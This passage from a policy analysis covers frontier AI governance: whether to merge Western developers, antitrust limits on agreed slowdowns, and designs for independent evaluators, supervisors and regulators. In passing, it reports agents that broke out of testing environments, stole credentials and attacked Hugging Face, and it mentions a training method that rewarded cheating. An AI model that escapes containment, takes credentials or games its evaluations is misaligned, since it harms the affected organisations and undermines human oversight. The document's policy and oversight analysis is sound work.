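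Even a short pause could be useful if most of the danger comes near the end of takeoff. Gan's main example puts three quarters of the hazard in the last 3 months of an 18-month takeoff. In early 2026, OpenAI was roughly four months behind Anthropic in cyber ability, so Anthropic could not have paused much longer than that without losing its lead, while a project with no close rival could pause for a year.

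Supporters can also argue that outside evaluators could provide the same checks as rivals, but without building dangerous systems of their own. A single project might also be more secure. In the earlier example, five developers had only a 59 percent chance of all keeping their models safe, and one project could have a much better chance, especially with government help.

### Why Hadshar and Davidson oppose merging

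Hadshar and Davidson accept that one Western project would probably reduce racing among Western companies. They doubt the reduction would be large, because teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could slow separate companies too. The effect on the race with China is less clear. Combining all Western computing power might give the United States a longer lead and so more time to pause. But China might merge its own developers in response, try harder to steal American models, or even blockade Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. American leaders might also find it politically harder to slow down after creating the project to beat China.

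The effect on security is uncertain for similar reasons. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to do it, but it would be a more valuable target and might face serious attacks earlier. If those attacks lowered its chance of protecting its models below 59 percent, it would do worse than the five separate developers. Hadshar and Davidson think merging would protect models better against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying. They also see no reason in principle why the government could not protect several companies.

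Their main objection is that the project would make it easier for a small group to seize power. There would be no other Western developer with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would not need to sell its best models to keep up with competitors, so everyone else might have only much weaker ones. It would probably also work more closely with the White House than several companies could, because there is only one president. A government could impose checks on the project as a matter of policy, but Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop the project from ignoring them once it was powerful enough.

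They conclude that merging is probably harmful overall, but they call this a best guess and warn against being very confident in merging. Their conclusion depends partly on their estimate that misalignment has a less than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, well under Gan's 75 percent. Someone who agrees with Gan's figure could share all their fears about power and still prefer one project. They would also change their minds if regulation could not restrain separate companies, or if only a single project could keep its models secure. They think getting a good version of either arrangement matters more than which arrangement is chosen.

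### Designs between one project and many

Several proposals are designed to get the slower pace of a single project without giving one group control. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, is the most detailed. Nine democracies would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. They would ban frontier training anywhere else in their territory and hire one or more existing companies to do the work.

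The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into a model or whether to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore have to persuade at least five other founders. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centers.

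This design makes the founders complements, because a major project needs the consent of several of them. It therefore protects better against misuse by one government than a purely American project would. It protects less well against a mistake that all the founders share, since they would depend on the same few companies for information. If any one country can use the switches alone, a hostile or mistaken leader could stop useful work.

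MacAskill supports the plan only tentatively and worries about slow decisions and concentrated power. He also wants the project to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to secure a clear lead. That would bring AGI sooner, which he would accept in exchange for more ability to stop and start development.

Bostrom's open global investment model relies on shareholders instead of treaties. One or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people and governments worldwide could buy their shares. A rival country that owned part of the leading company might have less reason to race against it. The company and its home government could also restrain each other, and data centers in several countries would make it harder for any one government to seize the project. In the version with a single company, the government could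 restrict competitors or let the company buy them, which would require the government to waive antitrust law. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several.

Wide ownership is a weak check by itself. Shareholders see little of what happens inside a developer, and they usually profit when it moves quickly. Their shares may also carry few votes, as Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic do. Bostrom's model adds the most oversight if foreign governments buy enough voting shares to demand information, though he suggests that no single country should own more than perhaps 20 percent.

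Hadshar and Davidson mention a design in which one central project would do only the first stage of training and the safety tests. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with many private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. This would preserve much of the competition that customers see, and companies that received the weights could look for faults the project had missed. But every product would inherit the same hidden faults, and the companies might hesitate to criticize the project because it would decide what they received.

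A milder version keeps several developers but limits the leader's advantage. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring the leader to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Rivals could then examine and resist the leader's systems more easily. But they would also stay close enough behind the leader to make a pause difficult, which is the problem a single project is meant to solve.

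None of these designs would stop outsiders from starting a competing project. MacAskill's model is Intelsat, an international satellite organization that the United States helped found and at first dominated. Bostrom points out that the Soviet Union and other socialist countries responded by building a rival network, Intersputnik.

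## Can competing developers lawfully agree to slow down?

Developers that agreed to slow down could get some of the safety benefit of a single project while remaining separate companies. Under American antitrust law, they can probably share reports of dangerous incidents and write safety tests together, but an agreement to stop training or releasing models could be illegal whatever its purpose. The leaders of four developers spoke in favor of a slowdown on September 12, 2026, and six days later four of their customers sued the companies. The accord the companies signed at the White House later that month does not limit the pace of AI development.

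### What a joint slowdown could gain and lose

A developer that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked every AI developer to stop its training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer stopped, because none could be confident that the others would.

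An agreement could solve that problem by binding all developers at once. In Gan's model, three developers under a common rule choose the same slow pace as a single developer. Unlike a merger, an agreement also leaves each company with its own models, staff and security.

Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that cooperation gives each developer a stake in the others' commitment to safety. However, an agreement could also give rivals a stake in each other's reputations, and so less reason to expose one another.

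Suppose a developer finds a serious fault in a rival's model. If only the rival has to stop work, exposing the fault might win the developer $60 million in new business. If an agreement makes every developer stop for a month, at a cost of $100 million each, reporting the fault wins the developer no customers and loses it $100 million. The developer would still watch for secret training runs, because a rival that cheats gets ahead. The agreement could therefore make developers better at catching cheats but less willing to report faults.

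In 1969 the Department of Justice accused the four largest American carmakers and their trade association of agreeing since 1953 to hold back competition in pollution controls, using joint research on smog as cover. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. If the accusation was true, no carmaker had to fear that a rival would show cleaner cars were possible.

### From a July letter to a White House accord

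The rules on cooperation between rivals were already unclear when AI companies began asking about them. In December 2024, the Department of Justice and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on the subject, which had described "safety zones" for collaborations unlikely to harm competition. In early 2026, the agencies opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance. Felstead reports that several commenters asked the agencies to protect safety cooperation between AI developers.

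In July, senior employees of several leading developers signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, asking the government to support a worldwide effort to slow the automation of AI research. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) proposed that all frontier developers improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over computers across the internet. He argued that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

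Under Amodei's plan, each developer would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Developers in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei recognized that antitrust law could get in the way of agreements between developers, so he asked the government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

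Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis responded favorably the same day. Altman said OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law before starting.

Officials in Washington were less receptive. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, saying it could drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. On September 15, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. Godoy (2026) notes in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion. He had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines on cooperation, so he does not oppose all such guidance.

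On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them in a federal court in California, on behalf of all paying subscribers. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, largely through the public exchange of September 12, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption. The plaintiffs will have to prove that an agreement existed, and executives who publicly praise the same idea have not necessarily agreed to act on it. The companies also kept releasing new models.

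On September 29, six companies joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. China National Radio's *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026) describes four layers of control:

- internal controls and monitoring, partly to stop models from breaking into computer systems
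- an internal team that keeps those controls working and fixes problems
- an outside reviewer that assesses the controls independently
- an independent committee of the board that makes sure the company corrects whatever the others find

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord includes no penalties and no limit on the pace of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies were already taking some of the steps they agreed to or had promised to take them. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and promised the same day never to stifle AI's growth.

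In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration's term "moat-digging" means building barriers against competitors. The reported exemption is much wider than the waiver for safety conversations that Amodei mentioned in September.

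In November, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legal requirements for risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and rules on the overall pace. He still considered a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace development.

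### What antitrust law prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. A company that decides by itself to delay a model has made no agreement, so Section 1 does not apply. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They condemn a few kinds of agreement "per se", without hearing any justification. Fixing prices and limiting output are the standard examples, and a promise to stop developing and releasing AI models looks like a limit on output.

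A court might still consider the developers' justification. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court said that agreements to limit output are usually illegal whatever their justification. But it applied the rule of reason, which lets a court weigh justifications, because teams can't hold a season without agreeing on some limits. AI developers could argue that safe AI also requires some agreement, but their argument would be weaker because a developer can build a model without its rivals' help.

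Even under the rule of reason, a court might not count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead acknowledges that a court might be more lenient about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any sale.

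The possible damages make companies cautious even when they would probably win. A successful plaintiff receives three times its loss. Suppose 20 million subscribers each pay $240 a year and a court finds that a slowdown made their subscriptions worth 5 percent less. Their combined loss is $240 million a year, so the damages are $720 million for each year of the slowdown. State attorneys general can also sue, regardless of federal officials' views.

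Congress has relaxed antitrust rules for joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA), courts must judge qualifying projects by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of a project are liable only for actual damages instead of triple damages. The law covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research findings, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests amending it to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.

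Standards bodies, which write technical rules such as electrical codes, have similar protection, but the companies that take part in them do not. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that holds electrical wiring, packed a fire safety association's meeting with new members to vote down a plastic alternative. They said plastic was a fire hazard, but they also stood to lose sales to it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law applied to them.

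Companies that slow down because a statute requires it are not conspiring, and they can lobby together for such a statute. Encouragement from officials protects them much less. In 1940, the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that said federal officials had known of and approved their scheme to raise prices. The White House accord is therefore unlikely to protect anything the companies agree on at their regular meetings.

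The Defense Production Act gives a president one formal way to protect an agreement to slow down without a new law. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defense and gives participants a legal defense against antitrust claims. The government sponsored such an agreement for makers and distributors of medical supplies in 2020. Trump is unlikely to use the act for a slowdown because he has promised not to limit AI.

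### Incident reports, shared tests and pauses

| Agreement | Likely legal treatment | Terms that add legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share reports of incidents | Rule of reason, with NCRPA protection if it counts as joint research | Exchanging prices, release dates or product plans |
| Write safety tests together | Rule of reason, probably with NCRPA protection | Barring the sale of models that fail, or making the tests too expensive for small companies |
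| Pause development together | Possibly illegal per se, and outside the NCRPA | Firm commitments, with penalties for breaking them |

Incident reports are the easiest to defend. If OpenAI had told its rivals about the agents' message board in May, Anthropic might have searched its own records sooner. A useful report has to explain what happened, how the company noticed and what fixed it. It can leave out that the company's next model is three months late, information that would let rivals compete less hard.

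In 2015, Congress exempted the exchange of information about cyber threats from antitrust law. The credentials that OpenAI's agents stole would probably have qualified as such information. A report that a training method rewards cheating might not qualify, so Felstead recommends an explicit exemption for information about AI risks.

Shared tests are also fairly safe legally, as long as each company decides what to do with the results. OpenAI and Anthropic may have left unreleased models out of their 2025 tests of each other because they feared attracting regulators' attention. A joint rule against releasing models that fail is riskier because it limits what companies can sell. It could also keep out newcomers. OpenAI could easily afford a compulsory $20 million test, but a startup that had raised $40 million would have to spend half its money on it.

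Felstead uses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how the legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Under their proposal, when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other developers, which stop work on similar models. The developers investigate the danger and resume work once they have met agreed safety thresholds.

If each company decides for itself whether to stop, the legal risk is low, but the companies are unlikely to all stop. If they sign a contract with one another, they risk per se illegality. Each company could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and order the pauses. This is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market. A pause works best with firm commitments, notices to competitors and penalties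 for cheating, but a plaintiff would use those same features to prove an illegal agreement.

A pause that was legal in the United States would still not bind Chinese developers. The two countries agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he saw little reason to cooperate further while the United States was ahead.

### Exemption, existing law or cartel

People who want an exemption argue that the law is too slow and uncertain for AI. A company's lawyers can't promise that a court will accept a pause, and finding out could take years. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. If that rate held, the tasks would be about 500 times as long by the end of a three-year lawsuit. Felstead wants a narrow mechanism for safety cooperation and opposes a general exemption, which would also protect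 ordinary collusion.

Others think existing law already leaves companies enough room to work together on safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that they can do more of this work than the debate over a waiver suggests. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, put the question to antitrust experts in November. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance, such as "business review letters" in which the Department of Justice says whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert pointed out that industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another thought regulation in advance would be better than any agreement between the companies.

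This argument is convincing for incident reports and shared tests but much weaker for a pause, because a review letter does not bind state officials or private plaintiffs such as the subscribers who sued in September. One of the Chamber's experts also doubted that agencies may weigh safety against harm to competition at all, citing the engineers' case.

Those who suspect a cartel point to what the leading companies would gain. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse", although it also proposes a way to structure safety talks. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A slowdown could preserve Anthropic's lead. It could also save all the developers money. If four developers each spend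 $10 billion a year to keep up with one another, an agreement to halve that would save them $20 billion a year in total, even if it made nobody safer.

A profitable agreement can still be sincere, since a developer that really feared catastrophe would ask for the same agreement. The companies' willingness to accept outside inspection is better evidence of their motives, because a cartel would want to hide how it worked. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators without waiting for an exemption, which counts somewhat in its favor. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

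A statute imposing a pause would answer more of these objections than an exemption allowing companies to agree on one. Elected officials, rather than the companies, would decide how slowly to go and who had to comply, and the companies would not need permission to agree among themselves. Large companies could still lobby for requirements that keep out newcomers, which is part of Ferguson's concern.

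### Terms that would keep rivals checking one another

The most important term of an agreement to slow down is that each developer stays free to publish faults it finds in any other developer's system without asking the group. A promise not to criticize one another would remove much of the benefit of having several companies. If revealing a fault before it is fixed would be dangerous, the agreement could require a private report to an outside evaluator first, with publication after a fixed period.

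An outside evaluator should also decide when a pause begins and whom it covers. It could stop work on the faulty model first and extend the pause only to models with the same fault. In the earlier example, a developer whose own model was sound would again gain $60 million, instead of losing $100 million, by exposing its rival. A developer that shared the fault would still have a reason to keep quiet, so the evaluator would need to run its own tests rather than rely only on rivals' reports.

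Common tests should be a minimum, so that each developer keeps writing its own tests and can still win customers by being safer than the agreement requires. Developers should send their training and release plans only to the evaluator, which could check whether anyone was breaking the agreement without revealing those plans to competitors.

An agreement to slow down should not cover prices, pay or hiring. If the companies promised not to hire one another's staff, an engineer who refused to work on a dangerous project would have fewer other employers to turn to. New developers should be able to join on the same terms, and the agreement should expire after perhaps six months unless the participants can justify renewing it.

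Most of these terms would also make the agreement easier to defend in court, because they limit it to what safety requires. Penalties for breaking a pause are harder to defend under antitrust law. Without penalties, each developer has a reason to cheat, but writing them into a contract strengthens the case that the companies illegally agreed to restrict output. Congress could avoid that problem by setting the penalties by statute.

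## How can there be more checkers without more builders?

Organizations can find faults in AI systems without competing to build them. Governments can increase the number of these checkers by giving organizations legal access to AI systems, money that developers don't control and, in some cases, authority to stop a system. By December 2026, the European Union had the power to inspect and fine frontier developers but had not opened a formal case over that summer's break-ins. Most American checks were still voluntary.

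### The European Commission's powers

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to test it, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers strengthen both detection and refusal. A developer with $40 billion in annual sales could be fined up to $1.2 billion for shutting out the Commission's experts, a bigger deterrent than the bad publicity it would risk by shutting out METR.

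The first test of these powers concerns the agents that broke out of OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing environments. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October the Commission asked both companies to give details of the break-ins and say whether they had affected organizations in the EU. In early December it was still assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

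The main objection is that the act exempts research, and the break-ins happened during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disputed whether the act applied. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that argument fails, the Commission will have strong powers over released models but much weaker ones over the unreleased models behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

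### State laws and federal bills

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects some whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic helped pass both laws and Illinois's SB 315. He describes all three as transparency laws, so they mainly strengthen detection.

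California's definition of a reportable incident includes loss of control of a model only if it kills or injures someone, and the attack on Hugging Face did neither. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would close this gap by counting loss of control as an incident even if it did no harm, according to the online analysis *Congress moves at tech pace*. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the bill would also require independent audits of large frontier developers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether the auditors remained independent of the companies they audit.

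*The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would do less about misuse by the government itself, because it excludes the federal government's lawful activity from the risks it covers, as California's law does. So it would not address the lawful analysis of purchased data that worried Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill in July, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress meets in January.

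Federal rules could also reduce the number of checkers. A draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that many of the draft's duties closely match those in the state laws. Developers would keep much the same obligations, but state officials could no longer enforce their own versions if federal officials lost interest in enforcement. Supporters can argue that one national rule is cheaper to follow than fifty, especially for small companies. Congress could keep that advantage by writing one rule and letting state attorneys general enforce it.

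Another bill, Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, would make companies give the government early access to frontier models, which is now voluntary. Under Executive Order 14409, companies may let federal agencies test these models for cybersecurity risks up to 30 days before release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that the bill would not require developers to get approval before releasing a model or to fix problems the tests found.

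### Three executives' proposals

In June and July 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each proposed a new body to oversee frontier AI, though none of these bodies exists yet. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* found that all three leaders wanted outside testing before release but disagreed about who should have the final say.

| Proposal | Existing model | Who would test | What could happen after a bad result |
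|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | The Federal Aviation Administration | A government agency, or private organizations it authorizes | The government could block or reverse the release |
| Hassabis | FINRA, which oversees American brokers | A standards body funded mostly by industry, with federal agencies | Nothing binding at first, later no release in the United States |
| Altman | The International Atomic Energy Agency | A US-led international forum | Countries and companies that break the rules could lose access to models |

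Amodei's agency would be the strongest check. It would test for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. A president could use the agency to punish a disfavored company, so Amodei would limit its power to those four risks and add protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. The Pentagon case shows that courts can help enforce such limits, though they took six months to rule and then disagreed.

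In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes starting with voluntary reviews of up to 30 days and making them compulsory once the tests have proved reliable. Developers would help design the first tests, which could let them train their models to pass. To address this, he says the standards body should eventually write its own secret tests and update them perhaps every quarter. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

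This plan got furthest in Washington. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy report in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that within three days Bloomberg had revealed that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. A draft executive order then circulated inside the administration but stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

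Altman's proposed forum could reach beyond American borders. It would set standards, analyze risks and make advanced AI available to countries and companies that follow the rules. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) says the open question is enforcement, because inspectors can visit a nuclear plant but can see little of what happens inside a data center. Permanent evaluators at each developer could see some of this. Other governments might also fear depending on the US government, which cut all foreigners off from two Claude models in June.

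The strongest power in both Amodei's and Hassabis's plans applies at release. OpenAI's agents did their damage before release, so neither a blocked release nor a 30-day review would have stopped them.

### Who hires the evaluators

The White House accord will soon give the signatories more outside auditors. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the auditors are supposed to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on December 3, officials and company leaders set an end-of-month deadline for hiring them. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the accord will repeat the arrangement that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat.

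A common levy would stop an evaluator's income from depending on a developer's goodwill. Rosenbacke and colleagues want all participating developers to pay into a fund that an independent body manages. An evaluator that offended one developer would then lose nothing, instead of a fifth of its fees. A levy of 0.5% on the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to computing power this year would raise $250 million, about twice what Britain announced for its testing institute in 2023.

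With so few frontier developers, however, the fund would depend heavily on each of them. If the five largest paid in proportion to the computing power they used at the end of 2025, OpenAI alone would provide 28 percent. A company could still pressure evaluators by threatening to leave a voluntary fund. A compulsory levy and a year's reserves would weaken that threat.

The independent body could also assign evaluators, so that no developer could pick a lenient one. Few organizations now have the skills to do this work, but the fund could widen the choice by paying experienced evaluators to train new teams and by giving different parts of a review to groups with different methods. The United States does not require frontier developers to pay a common levy or to accept evaluators assigned by an outside body. The EU comes closer, because the Commission can choose its own experts.

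### Legal protection for testers and staff

Researchers who test public AI products can break a company's terms of use even when they mean no harm. Since 2022, the Justice Department has directed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main computer crime law, but companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. A law could protect people who test only their own accounts, avoid private data and report dangerous findings to the developer before publishing them. Those conditions would make it harder for criminals to pose as researchers, and theft and sabotage would still be illegal.

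Employees need different protection because they know things that no public test can reveal. California's law protects staff responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if they report certain dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with power to investigate. That list does not include outside evaluators such as METR, so the law might not protect the kind of conversation at issue in OpenAI's October dismissals, whichever side's account is right. The EU's whistleblower rules have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and they protect contractors as well as employees.

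Companies can object that broader protection would let staff give away trade secrets or instructions for dangerous uses. Lawmakers could limit the protection to disclosures made to registered evaluators that have promised confidentiality. Staff could then explain a problem to someone able to understand it, without choosing between a government office and the press.

### A supervisor with authority to stop a system

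A company may ignore an evaluator's warning even if the evaluator has perfect access. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want a supervisor inside each frontier developer, with an employee's access, independent pay and the power to block any action on a short, published list. The list would cover starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set level of capability, and letting agents operate outside a test environment.

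The supervisor would normally raise a concern with a named senior manager, then the board, then an independent outside body, with a time limit at each step. The person with authority to stop the work would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them. In June 2026, such a person could have ordered OpenAI to pause the ExploitGym test after the first alert.

Rosenbacke and colleagues borrow this design from bank supervision, whose limits showed when Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023. Switzerland's regulator had worried about the bank for years and had used many of its powers, but not the strongest, before the collapse. Supervisors would therefore have to record their decisions not to act, and somebody else would review those decisions.

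A supervisor can also stop too many projects. Suppose one reviews 100 training runs and releases a year, of which 2 are dangerous. If it stops 80 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly stops 5 percent of the others, it will order six or seven stops, about five of them mistaken. Rosenbacke and colleagues would allow a fast appeal and keep emergency stops short unless the outside body extended them. If each mistaken stop lasted two weeks, the five would delay separate projects by ten weeks in total. That delay is minor compared with serious harm the other stops might prevent, but significant if the dangerous projects would only have caused minor faults.

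Rosenbacke and colleagues say no frontier developer has described such a supervisor. They suggest starting with a contract, as New York's banks did. Before the United States had a central bank, the banks' clearing house examined its members and sometimes expelled them. The developers' contract would take effect only after a set number had signed, so that the first to sign would not have to slow down alone. A company could still withdraw when a stop became expensive, so the researchers think the arrangement eventually needs a law. Three of the four researchers work on tools for reviewing decisions, which gives them some commercial interest in the idea.

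### Mergers and public purchasing

Merger officials could protect checkers by considering whether a company is able to examine other companies' AI systems, as well as what it sells. When Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff, for example, the deal broke up an independent team that could have examined rivals' models. The 2023 US merger guidelines do not list the loss of such a team as a harm.

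Blocking the acquisition of an AI startup could preserve a builder along with a checker, which is a drawback for anyone worried about an AI race. Officials could instead approve the deal on condition that the buyer transfer the startup's testing team and tools to an independent organization, with several years of funding. They could also attach conditions to partnerships, such as voiding any term that lets a cloud company restrict what a developer tells evaluators. American courts might reject a case based only on safety, so Congress would probably have to authorize such conditions.

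Public buyers can strengthen detection by using one company's model for a task and another's to check the results. They could also put the same limits in every contract, so that a second supplier can't agree to do what the first refused. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want governments to ask every supplier who inside the company can stop a system, who outside it checks that decision, and what happens when development moves faster than checking.

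### Public computers and compulsory insurance

Public computing power would let universities examine models they could not otherwise afford to run. The United States has had a pilot program, the National AI Research Resource, since 2024, and SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster for California. Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips, each roughly comparable to an H100. Together they provide about 0.3 percent of the computing power OpenAI used at the end of 2025, so such a machine can support a great deal of testing without producing another frontier developer. However, researchers can run only the models they have, and they would need legal access to closed models for the most important tests.

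Compulsory insurance would create checkers with their own money at stake. Suppose an insurer must pay $500 million if a developer's agents cause a major accident, and it estimates the chance at 2 percent a year. Its expected loss is then $10 million a year. If a $1 million inspection would halve the risk, it would cut that year's expected loss by $5 million, so the insurer has good reason to insist on it. Unlike a lenient car-testing station in New York, an insurer that goes easy on a customer to win business also has to pay for the accident.

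Each American nuclear plant needs about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, the operators of every reactor contribute. A similar rule for AI would give developers a reason to expose a rival's carelessness before it caused damage they had to help pay for. Insurers have few past AI accidents on which to base prices, and none could pay for a global catastrophe. But they could cover break-ins and other limited accidents, and preventing those might also remove causes of larger ones. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires such insurance.

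### Capture, cost and a single regulator

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to handle certification, while startups and open-source developers would struggle. All three executives could therefore believe in their proposals and still profit from them. Keeping them from writing the rules would be a partial safeguard, but this is difficult because experts are scarce, and many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or hope to.

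Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that supervisors serve fixed terms, declare their interests and wait before taking a job with a developer. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing did part of the regulator's checking of the plane before two crashes killed 346 people. An AI agency that relied on developers to run its tests would approve their systems without adding an independent check.

The cost to small companies depends on how lawmakers set thresholds and fees. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, wherever it came from. A threshold based on performance fits that aim better than one based on a fixed amount of computing power, because developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power. If a levy proportional to computing power funded the tests, a new frontier developer would not need $20 million for its first test.

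A regulator can also become a single point of failure if everyone else relies on its approval. Suppose an agency finds 60 percent of dangerous faults, while five independent evaluators each find 30 percent. All six together would find 93 percent. If the evaluators lost their funding because the agency seemed to make them unnecessary, the figure would fall to 60. Governments can reduce that danger by requiring approval without letting it protect developers from lawsuits, and by leaving outside evaluators free to publish what the agency missed.

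### When checking takes longer than building

Even with more checkers, reviews may still be too slow. If a developer finishes a model every six weeks and a proper review takes ten weeks, a single team can review only six of the ten models built in 60 weeks. Two teams taking alternate models could keep up, but each review would still end four weeks after the next model was ready. Adding teams would shorten each review only if they could divide the work among them.

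Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish both times for every new generation of models, with the review's contents fixed in advance. They call unresolved findings that carry over into the next generation "review debt". A developer could make its figures look better by starting the first clock late or choosing an easy review, so the supervisor would eventually measure both times instead. Even accurate figures would not prove a model safe, because the length of a review does not show how good it is.

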